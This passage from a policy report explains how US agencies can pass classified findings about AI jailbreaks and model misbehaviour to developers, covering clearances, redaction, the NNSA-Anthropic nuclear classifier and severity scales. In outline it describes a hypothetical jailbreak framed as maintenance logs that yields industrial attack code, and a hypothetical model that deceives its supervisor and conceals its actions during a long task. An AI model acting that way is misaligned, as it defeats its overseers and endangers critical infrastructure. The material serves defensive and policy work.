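The developer keeps the content but must accept handling conditions that could interfere with the repair. For example, the obvious use for a set of jailbreak prompts is to train a classifier on them, but trained models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data. ISOO issued guidance in 2026 on how agencies should handle CUI and classified information when they use AI tools, but a developer's position will depend on its agreement with the agency, which should state whether the developer may train on what it receives.

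### Emergencies and the duty to warn

In an emergency, an agency can show the engineer the classified finding itself. Under the 2009 order, an agency head or a designee may disclose classified information to people who are not eligible to see it if lives are in immediate danger or the disclosure is needed "in defense of the homeland". The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and promptly tell the agency the information came from. It can disclose the information even if the originating agency had required others to ask before sharing it.

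The clause would fit well if attackers were using the maintenance-log trick against a real dam tonight. It would be hard to apply to a jailbreak that only a government tester has ever used. "Defense of the homeland" could cover much more than a threat to life, but an official who relied on that phrase for an ordinary finding would be risking her career.

The information would also stay classified after the engineer heard it, so he couldn't explain the problem to colleagues who were not on the list of recipients. If his new filter contained the secret detail, its code might be classified too. An emergency disclosure works best when the engineer can do something simple, such as switching off a feature, while the agency writes a tearline.

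Intelligence agencies also have a duty, with some exceptions, to warn people whom somebody is planning to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that the duty covers foreigners as well as Americans and extends to threats against institutions, workplaces and other buildings. The warning goes to the intended victims or to whoever is responsible for protecting them, so a plot against the dam would oblige the agency to warn the dam's operator, but probably not the company whose chatbot wrote the code. A jailbreak with no plot behind it would not trigger the duty.

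Both intelligence directives appear to be in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists them and notes that intelligence policies are under review, but ODNI has archived that site and no longer updates it. An FAS index that marks withdrawn directives does not mark either of these as withdrawn. Congress has also built on the duty to warn in *Title 50, §3374* of the U.S. Code, which refers to procedures under the directive "or any successor directive". Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected the duty to continue even if the directive were replaced.

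### Why Restricted Data needs its own route

None of this is enough to release Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that only the Energy Department can declassify. Even the emergency clause in the 2009 order does not by itself permit its release. If an NSA tester's report contains one sentence of Restricted Data, the NSA can't declassify that sentence itself. It could cut the sentence and release the rest, but someone who knows the secret would have to check that the remaining text doesn't reveal it.

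The Energy Department could declassify the sentence but would be very unlikely to do so if it gave a working detail of a bomb. The developer should not want it declassified either, because receiving the correct answer in order to block it would put that answer on the company's computers. The practical solution is to write something new without the secret, such as a description of the kinds of question that should cause concern.

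Even then, the developer's own tests may produce Restricted Data. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that a model which assembles weapons instructions from public sources has a high chance of breaking the Act. That may be too confident, because the post relies on a 1979 case that left the law unsettled. The government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question. Still, a developer that asks its chatbot for realistic bomb-making answers to test a filter should probably talk to the Energy Department first.

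### How much detail to send

Whichever route the agency uses, it has to choose how much to tell the developer. The table lists the options from least to most detailed.

| What the agency sends | What a safeguards team could do with it | What an alignment team could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about an area: "The chatbot sometimes gives unsafe help with industrial control systems" | Search its logs, attack its own filters in that area, or tighten them for everyone | Reread its own transcripts for similar behaviour |
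| Topic indicators: features that separate a suspicious request from an ordinary one | Build a classifier that looks for those features | Design tests around the circumstances described |
| Synthetic examples: invented prompts that work the same way on a harmless subject | Train a filter and check whether it catches the trick | Rerun the situation with small changes to see what sets off the behaviour |
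| Full transcripts, with the instructions and tools the model had | See which filter let each message through | Judge whether the model's aims, a bad instruction or a mistaken belief explains what it did |

A warning that names only an area is easy to clear for release but can be hard to act on well. If the safeguards team knows only that the problem involves industrial control systems, it may tighten the filter until the chatbot refuses to help real maintenance engineers, and its own testers may never think of maintenance logs. But a vague warning can still be useful to an alignment team that has plenty of its own transcripts. Anthropic found three real incidents in 2026 by going back through transcripts it already had, and with a hint from the government, a team would at least know what to look for.

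For most jailbreaks, synthetic examples seem the best choice. The tester could replace the dam with a training system whose manual is public and keep the maintenance log. She then has to try the new prompt on the chatbot, because the engineer would waste days on an example that doesn't work. If the chatbot refuses, either the trick depended on something about the dam or she has changed more than she realised. If it complies, she can send the prompt and the reply with the date and the exact version of the model.

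An invented example works less well for behaviour that emerges over a long task. Suppose a model attacking a secret network decides after 300 steps to deceive its supervisor. The example would have to reproduce the repeated failures, instructions and tools that led to this, and the tester may not know which of them mattered. The alignment team could still build its own test from a description such as "The model began to conceal its actions after several failed attempts, when the instructions implied that the task was solvable." If the behaviour didn't recur, however, the team would not know whether the model was fine or the test was wrong, and somebody with a clearance would have to read the original.

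The agency could share the finding in stages, sending the warning about an area on the first day, the indicators a week later and the examples when they are ready. The safeguards team could then start on a temporary fix before everything arrives. Messages that are harmless individually may reveal a secret together, just as a collection of public facts can, so whoever approves each new message should reread the earlier ones.

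### How the NNSA and Anthropic did it

The fullest public example is the nuclear classifier that the NNSA and Anthropic built together. NNSA staff began testing Claude in a secure environment in April 2024 and spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. They used what they learned to write a shareable list of indicators, which Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned into the classifier.

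Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check that the classifier worked. Neither could show the other its best evidence, because the NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency. So Anthropic took some example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and the two sides repeated the process, an exchange the company considered harder than the engineering.

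Anthropic announced the result in August 2025, sixteen months after the testing began. That would be far too long to wait for a finding about a jailbreak, but the NNSA had to cover a whole field of knowledge, and nobody had done this before. A second list, on chemical weapons for example, ought to take less time.

Anthropic's account leaves out whether the testers got anything dangerous from Claude. The safeguards team could build its filter without knowing this, but the people deciding whether to release the next model would want to know, because a list of worrying topics doesn't show how much the model can help with any of them.

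### What the test figures imply

As well as catching 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, the classifier labelled 96.2% of all the test prompts correctly. These three figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. If *h* is the share that were harmful, then

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

and *h* is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. Nearly three quarters of the test consisted of people asking about nuclear weapons for bad reasons.

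FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

Zero false alarms in 81 harmless conversations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 81 right, so by the usual statistical standard, the test can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

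The false alarm rate would matter a great deal in real use, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb. Suppose that in some period 100,000 people have harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 20 have harmful ones. The classifier would catch about 19 of the 20 harmful conversations. It would also flag 3,700 harmless ones at a false alarm rate of 3.7%, or 100 at a rate of 0.1%. A safeguards team could easily review 119 conversations but would struggle with 3,719. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Artificial prompts take little effort to produce, so this seems a fairly easy improvement.

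It is also unclear whether Anthropic got the final figures from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the classifier. If it reused prompts, the classifier probably does somewhat worse on new ones.

False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% of mistakes as harmless conversations that the tool had flagged, and was corrected because they were harmful conversations that the tool had let through.

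### False alarms in real use

Anthropic ran the classifier experimentally on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it raised false alarms, such as those on conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarises groups of flagged conversations together. With this added context, the tool correctly classified the conversations as discussions of current events. Anthropic did not publish the false alarm rate for real traffic, though that figure would be more informative than the rate of zero from the test.

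The company admits that its artificial prompts were clearer than real conversations. Synthetic examples generally have this weakness because people who invent harmful prompts tend to make them obviously harmful, while a real weapons designer would presumably try to sound like a student.

Some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, but the testers weren't trying to evade the classifier, so it remains unclear how well it would work against someone who was.

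### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf regards the project as "security theater". She is a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarizes her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

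The same reasoning casts doubt on the NNSA's list. If the testers asked Claude a thousand questions about bomb design and got no secrets, they could not tell whether they had asked the wrong questions or Claude didn't know the answers. A year of testing a model that reveals no secrets therefore can't show that the list covers the questions that matter.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the project are that the physics behind reactors also applies to weapons, and that it wants to watch for dangerous knowledge as its models become more capable. These reasons suggest part of a reply. A model can become dangerous without reading a secret document if it can work out the missing steps from public ones. It makes sense to have the filter running before then, especially since nobody can be sure of noticing when that happens.

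The NNSA's staff already know which parts of weapons work are difficult, so they can list the warning signs even if Claude answers every question wrongly. The classifier sorts conversations by what the user seems to want, so it could also alert Anthropic to a would-be bomb maker whom Claude couldn't help.

These replies are a fairly good defence of having the filter, but they don't show that the list is complete. Since the test prompts were developed from the NNSA's examples, the 94.8% measures how well the classifier recognises the subjects the NNSA included. If the NNSA left a subject off the list to protect a secret, that subject was probably missing from the test too. Only people who know the secrets can look for such gaps, by retesting the finished filter in a classified setting.

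Training a model on the secrets would allow a better test, but Khlaaf opposes that too. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote, is mainly about using AI to license nuclear power plants. It warns that models trained on sensitive nuclear data would retain some of it, that attackers could extract it, and that AI companies lack the expertise to protect it. This is a good argument for the NNSA's method, whatever Khlaaf thinks of the result, because Anthropic got a working filter without receiving the secrets. The report also argues that attackers can get around any guardrail on a generative model. Government testers got around Anthropic's other filters in 2025, but a filter that experts can beat is still useful if it stops most amateurs.

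### Whether other developers have used the list

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the NNSA's list. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) gives an update on its research with nuclear experts, but it concerns whether AI could help people steal nuclear material or sabotage civilian plants. Some companies may be using the list without saying so, since a developer has little to gain from disclosing what its filters look for.

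Copying the filter may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another company could take the list and generate its own prompts, but it would need the NNSA to confirm that the labels were right. Anthropic described its work as a blueprint for developers to follow in partnership with the agency, and the NNSA has a limited number of staff who both know the classified information and have time to check a company's labels.

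The NNSA's relationship with Anthropic has since become uncertain. Early in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. That March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products. It isn't clear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic can keep running the classifier on its own, but it can't update the list without the NNSA, because only the agency knows which new questions have become worrying.

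## Clearing the developer's staff and premises

If an agency can't remove the classified information from a finding, it can try to get the developer's engineers cleared to read it. This suits findings that lose their value when rewritten, such as a long transcript of an AI agent misbehaving on a classified network. But getting clearance is slow, and officials designed the clearance system for companies that build missiles and submarines.

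The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets firms and their staff for the Pentagon. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and a few other agencies do their own vetting, but the rest must arrange for the Pentagon to do it. That includes Commerce, which houses CAISI, so even a clearance that CAISI requested would normally go through the Pentagon.

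### Finding a sponsor

A developer cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it, and the developer must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. This need is less obvious for the developer of the chatbot with the maintenance-log flaw than for a shipyard that needs plans to build submarines. The developer has not agreed to build anything for the government, which tested its product and found a fault.

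The rule's definition of a "classified contract" offers a way round this, because it covers any contract, licence, agreement or grant that a company cannot carry out without access to secrets. The rule also extends to cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but pays the company nothing. CAISI could therefore write into a testing agreement that the developer will help analyse and repair whatever the testers find. That would give CAISI a reason to sponsor the company and help show that the engineer is assisting with a governmental function, as he must be before he can read the report. It is not public whether any of CAISI's five agreements does this.

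A developer with no agreement has no obvious sponsor. A cleared cloud company that runs the developer's model for the military could sponsor the developer, but only if their joint work required access to classified information.

Clearing staff in advance is also hard. Companies must limit clearance requests to the minimum number of employees they need, and may not use them "to establish a cache of cleared employees". This rule saves investigators much unnecessary work, but it prevents a developer from clearing five researchers in case a serious finding turns up next year. A standing agreement under which the developer regularly receives classified findings would probably solve the problem.

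### Managers, investors and locked rooms

Once it has a sponsor, the developer must show that it is an American company, located in the United States, with a record of lawful conduct. It appoints a senior manager who is accountable for the whole operation, a security officer who runs it, and an official who watches for insider threats. One employee can hold more than one of these jobs. Anyone who holds one needs a clearance at the same level as the company's and must be a US citizen unless circumstances are exceptional.

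Other directors and executives can either get clearances or have the board formally exclude them from classified information. If the board excludes someone, it must also affirm that the person's position would not let them harm the company's classified work. This could be awkward for an AI developer, because the executive who decides when to release a model might be excluded from seeing classified findings about its flaws.

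DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The developer fills in a form about its foreign investors, debts and income, and officials consider, among other things, whether the investor's country has a record of spying on the United States. The remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- If a foreign fund owns shares but has no right to a board seat, a board resolution shutting it out of classified work may be enough.
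- If it can appoint a director but doesn't control the company, the developer may need a security agreement and at least one cleared outside director.
- If it effectively owns the company, it may have to hand its votes to cleared American trustees. It can sometimes keep a minority voice on the board instead, but access to Top Secret information or Restricted Data then generally requires a further finding that this serves the national interest.

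Foreign ownership remains under review after a company is cleared, and the company must report material changes. At a March meeting covered in the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026), a participant complained that the 30 days allowed for significant changes was too short. The deadline would probably burden AI developers more than it does a shipyard, because they raise money often.

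The sponsoring agency then fills in a contract security form that lists which parts of the work are secret. The developer's staff apply for personal clearances, which can be processed at the same time as the company's.

A facility clearance covers the company, not its buildings. The developer needs separate approval to store secret documents and to process them on its own computers, and the most closely held intelligence requires a specially accredited room. Until it has these, its cleared staff have to read the finding on somebody else's premises.

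A cleared developer gains the right to formally challenge a classification it thinks is unnecessary. If the agency has not replied within 120 days, the developer can appeal to the interagency panel.

### How long it takes

DCSA does not publish a processing time for facility clearances. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that the agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. DCSA says it aims to finish vetting 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving a package and the rest within 30, with any measures against foreign influence taking 45 days on average. Even if it meets that target, the company's security officials need personal clearances, which take much longer.

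A Secret clearance for contractors' staff took 156 days and a Top Secret one 227 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). These are DCSA's figures for the fastest 90% of cases, so they exclude the slowest 10%. A government oversight council published lower government-wide figures for the same quarter, according to Jones in *DCSA Processing Times*. It gave 205 days for Top Secret and 104 for Secret, and later changed the Secret figure to 92 without mentioning the revision. Even 92 days is more than twice the 40-day target that *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* gives for Secret cases.

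DCSA can grant an interim clearance while an investigation continues, if nothing worrying has come up. It normally lasts up to a year. An interim Secret clearance does not allow access to Restricted Data, and foreign citizens can't get one.

The government pays for the background investigations. The developer's main costs are security staff, secure rooms and separate computers, and these depend heavily on whether it keeps secrets on its own premises or only sends people to read them elsewhere.

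### Routes for companies outside the defence industry

Three other routes avoid some of these steps. The regulations still provided for all three in July 2026 but do not show how often agencies use them.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can clear people in private companies and share classified information with them to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The department does most of the security officer's job itself, which would spare a developer a lot of work. However, the programme fits a company that operates a dam better than one that develops a chatbot. The eCFR defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health, and gives banks and power plants as examples. A large AI developer could plausibly argue that it now qualifies. Even then, the programme covers only cybersecurity,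 so it would suit findings about a jailbreak that produces attack code but not about one that helps someone grow a pathogen.

The Energy Department can issue access permits for Restricted Data to companies that need information about civil uses of atomic energy, such as enriching uranium for power plants. A developer that wanted to know which details of bomb design its chatbot got right would probably not qualify.

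The simplest route is to brief one or two named people. The industrial security rules do not limit an agency's power to give access to individuals it chooses, so the company may not need a facility clearance. Executive Order 12968, which governs eligibility for access, allows access for a one-time project with a fixed end. But the person must still pass the usual investigation, so this route is quick only for someone who already has a clearance or can get a temporary one.

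### A developer with 40 alignment researchers

Suppose a government test has produced a Secret transcript in which a model deceives its supervisor. Suppose also that the developer's alignment team has 40 researchers, 16 of whom are foreign citizens. Of the 24 Americans, two still hold valid Secret clearances from earlier jobs, four don't want to apply, and 18 are willing. The agency agrees that the work requires six of those 18. The company has no facility clearance, and none of its three security officials has a personal clearance.

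| Type of briefing | Researchers | How soon | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, for people already cleared | 2 | One week (assumed) | A government building |
| Secret, with interim clearances for six more | 8 | 60 days (assumed) | A government building, or the developer's office once it has approved storage |
| Secret, with final clearances | 8 | About 156 days | The same |
| Top Secret | 8 | About 227 days | An accredited room, probably the government's |
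| Restricted Data at the Secret level | 8 | At least 156 days, plus the Energy Department's permission | Wherever the department approves |

After five months, a fifth of the team could read the transcript, assuming all nine new applicants (six researchers and three officials) fall within the fastest 90% of cases. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A delay for one of the officials could hold up the whole company.

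None of the foreign citizens appears in the table. The rules allow a "limited access authorization" for a foreigner with rare skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, if no suitable American is readily available. The authorization cannot cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence, which probably excludes most of what the NSA would want to share. At best, the developer might get one of its 16 foreign researchers authorized to see a civilian agency's finding. Google DeepMind would have a bigger problem because its main office is in London. Its British staff might have better access if they held British clearances and the finding came through UK AISI.

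These waits are too long for a developer to clear new people to fix an urgent jailbreak. Under the 30-day half-life assumed earlier, somebody else has a 97% chance of finding the flaw within 156 days. A safeguards team should ask for a rewritten version instead. An alignment team studying why a model deceived its supervisor can better tolerate a five-month wait, since the answer may still help with the next model. In either case, the two people who are already cleared are very valuable, and a developer that expects to work with the government should know who they are.

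### What a cleared engineer can do with a secret

Suppose the engineer who runs the chatbot's filters is one of those two. He drives to a government building, leaves his phone outside, and reads all thirty-two pages of the tester's report. He now knows how the maintenance-log trick works and could write a filter for it in an afternoon.

If the two paragraphs describing the flaw are still marked Secret, an engineer cleared to read them may not be able to fix it. He cannot tell his manager why the filter is necessary. A colleague without a clearance normally reviews his code, and would learn the secret from a rule that blocks attack requests phrased as maintenance logs. He cannot put the tester's prompts into the company's training system or ask its coding assistant for help, because nobody has approved those computers for classified information. Even proposing that the team spend the week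 testing maintenance logs would reveal the secret.

The company must investigate any suspected leak of classified information and report a confirmed one. Its final report must include the name and social security number of the person mainly responsible and describe any disciplinary action. A cautious engineer might well decide not to discuss a classified finding or fix the problem, for fear of being named in such a report.

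A cleared engineer is probably most useful when he helps the government write something his uncleared colleagues can read. He can sit with the tester, point to the sentences his team needs and ask her agency to release them. He can also try her invented examples and tell her which ones could help train a filter. One cleared person who does this well may be more useful than eight who have read the report but can't discuss it with their 32 other colleagues.

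If the findings must stay classified, the developer has to set up a small classified workplace with cleared reviewers and an approved computer system. Examining transcripts there is feasible, but retraining a frontier model would be much harder because it takes an enormous number of chips. The government may eventually supply some of the computing power. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered a plan for high-security AI computing centres and a national security "test range" for AI, subject to funding. However, these are meant for government work, and the memorandum does not guarantee developers access to them.

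### Whether the classifier is secret too

If the engineer gets an approved computer and trains a classifier on the tester's original prompts, it is unclear whether the classifier would itself be classified. The industrial security rule dates from 2020 and does not deal with trained models. It requires a contractor's staff to carry over the secrecy markings when they "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" classified information. Nobody can simply read the prompts off the numbers that make up a classifier, but models can memorise pieces of their training data, so a cautious official could reasonably call the classifier a new form of the same information.

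If the classifier is Secret, the developer cannot run it on its commercial servers, and the chatbot's users are no safer than before.

Keeping the numbers in a vault would not protect everything, because anyone using the chatbot can see what it refuses. If a nuclear classifier blocks questions about one alloy but allows the same questions about nine others, a user who tries all ten could learn which alloy matters without seeing the classifier. A developer can reduce this risk by blocking a wider range of questions, but the chatbot will then refuse more innocent ones. The maintenance-log filter reveals much less, since someone who notices it has most likely been trying the trick already.

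It seems more sensible to judge a classifier by what an outsider could learn from using or stealing it than by whether its training data was secret. The sponsoring agency makes the final decision because it alone controls the contract's classification guidance. Before training begins, the developer should ask the agency to state on the contract security form whether the classifier, its answers and its error rates will be secret. It is safer still to train on invented examples and use the secret ones only for testing. The NNSA avoided the problem by giving Anthropic an unclassified list of indicators to start from.

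### The burden on the researcher

A researcher who applies for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about her finances, travel, foreign contacts and drug use. Someone at her company checks that it is complete, but the company may not use the answers for anything else. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. Once she is cleared, her employer must report adverse information about her to the government. If she withdraws, it must report that and her reason.

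She also signs a secrecy agreement with the government, which still binds her after she leaves the company. People who see the most closely held intelligence must also submit related writing for review before they publish it, and the government can take up to 30 working days to respond. The courts have enforced such agreements strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he published without review, although the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no secrets.

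Accepting a security clearance is a bigger sacrifice for an alignment researcher than for most defence engineers, because alignment researchers build their careers on publishing. A researcher who has read a secret transcript of a model deceiving its supervisor may want to write a paper on deception the following month. Even if her ideas came from public work, she would have to worry about proving it. If she moved to another developer, she could not warn her new colleagues that their model might do the same thing. Some good researchers will reasonably refuse clearance, and they may be the ones with the most to publish about the problem.

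### What NSPM-11 offers and threatens

NSPM-11 offers willing AI companies help with vetting their staff, and technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. But a company can vet its researchers for ties to foreign spies without any of them being cleared to read classified information. Outside experts also mostly want vetting in order to protect the company's own technology. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, calls for vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities and, separately, for the government to share classified intelligence about threats with AI developers.

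The memorandum also orders work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. If agencies cleared these experts in advance, the experts could help testers turn secret findings into a form that a developer could use. A reservist who also worked for a developer would have the same problem as the cleared engineer after returning to the office.

The threat comes from a clause that requires defence, intelligence and other national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

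Under one of the policies, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders understandably don't want a supplier to change a tool in the middle of an operation. But the policy could also delay repairs, because a new filter against maintenance logs might count as a material modification. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw could fix its public chatbot the same day but still need permission to fix the military's version.

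Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it. The memorandum mentions arrangements for testing and for sharing intelligence about threats, so its drafters evidently saw that ending a contract could end these too. But the agency head must personally report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. An official who wants to keep talking to an unpopular developer must therefore persuade her boss to defend the relationship in writing.

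A developer can also lose its clearances if its contract is cancelled. If that contract was its only reason to see classified information, DCSA can end the facility clearance, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. Its cleared staff lose their access even if they have done nothing wrong. The company would need a new sponsor to get the clearances back.

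### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The dispute did not concern whether the government should tell Anthropic about flaws in Claude.

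The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defence contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work.

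Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The designation stands for now. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

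The Pentagon has been moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete. Fewer people will then be using Claude on secret networks, so there should be fewer classified findings about it. But fewer people at Anthropic may have a reason to hold a clearance when a finding does come up. It isn't public whether the dispute has affected the company's facility clearance. To hold one, a company must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security, and the Pentagon judges this for most agencies. It would be odd for one part of the department to call Anthropic a supply chain risk while another certified that it could be trusted with secrets.

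The break has not ended all contact. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos despite the blacklist, and Anthropic began discussing its encryption discoveries with the agency in the summer. But both sides badly needed those conversations. A nervous official has much less reason to call a company her department is fighting in court when the finding is an ordinary jailbreak, or a puzzling transcript that only an alignment researcher would care about.

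A developer could reduce this risk by keeping its agreement on safety findings separate from any sale. If CAISI sponsored the clearance, losing a military contract would not by itself end the developer's need for access, though the Pentagon would still do the vetting. The Energy Department does its own vetting and would be a more independent sponsor, but it has also been reviewing its contracts with Anthropic.

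## Delivering the finding, making the fix and checking it

Once an agency has a version of the finding it may share, an official has to get it to someone who will act on it, and someone has to check that the fix works. No public American rule sets out these steps for flaws in AI models. But software companies have long had a routine for handling reports of flaws, and government testers and AI developers followed a similar one in 2025.

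### A name and a channel

The official should know whom to contact before she has anything to send. The developer should name a contact in its safeguards team and another in its alignment team, each with a deputy for holidays.

Someone senior at the developer also has to be responsible for the response. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. The paper covers outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access, but the advice suits government findings too. An executive who wants to launch on time can easily overrule an engineer but would find it harder to overrule a board.

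An agency that rarely deals with AI companies will have to use whatever channel it can find. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. One exception is Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover weapons. Anthropic also promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a team will watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

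The finding's markings determine how it can be delivered. Released text can go by encrypted email or through a reporting portal. If any text is still classified, a cleared employee has to read it in an approved room. Developers also need to keep the report out of their training data, because a model trained on a test may pass it without having changed in any other way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its test items private for this reason but publishes every result.

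### What the report needs

For the maintenance-log trick, the engineer needs a working example, the exact version of the chatbot, the safeguards that were on at the time, and how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. The success rate is easy to forget, but it matters because chatbots answer differently each time. If a jailbreak works half the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a one in eight chance of seeing only refusals, and might reply that the flaw doesn't exist. If it works one time in ten, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time. A figure such as "11 of 20 attempts" is therefore very useful to the engineer, and it will seldom reveal anything about a dam.

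The list of active safeguards matters because testers often work under easier conditions than attackers. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological weapons in 2025, OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts and let the testers read the internal reasoning of its monitoring models. The testers found some failures that an outsider would have struggled to find. A developer that didn't know the testers had such help could badly misjudge how urgent their report was.

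A report of unintended behaviour should come with the full transcript and set-up, the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, and a note on whether the behaviour came back after the tester corrected any faulty instructions. If the agency had to cut secret passages, it should mark each cut and describe the kind of material it removed. Otherwise a researcher may try to explain the behaviour from a gap in the record without realising that the agency created it.

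*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a good list of what a finding about a dangerous capability should state: which bottleneck the model removes or weakens; how this changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved; what human help and physical constraints remain; and whether the same ability helps defenders. An executive would learn a lot from "An attacker no longer needs an experienced control engineer but still needs to get inside the building," and an agency might well be able to release that sentence even when the transcript has to stay secret.

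The developer should acknowledge the report the same day and then try to reproduce the finding. If it can't, the tester should rerun her example on the current version before anyone disputes the finding, because the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

### A scale for severity

A safeguards team with thirty open reports has to decide which to fix first. In June 2026, after a dispute over how serious one bypass of Fable 5 was, Anthropic proposed a common severity scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July it published a fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

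The rating starts from four scores. *Capability gain* is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. *Breadth* is how many different attacks the jailbreak works for. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

Adding the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, regardless of how it would score on the other three. Anyone applying the scale may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed flaw.

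Suppose the testers have tried the maintenance-log trick on other equipment and compared the results with rival chatbots. If all four scores run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the trick might come out like this:

| Axis | What the testers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Working attack code that rival chatbots can't write, though a specialist could in a few days | 3 |
| Breadth | Several kinds of industrial equipment, but no other hacking tasks | 2 |
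| Ease of weaponization | Works by the second or third attempt once somebody knows the trick | 3 |
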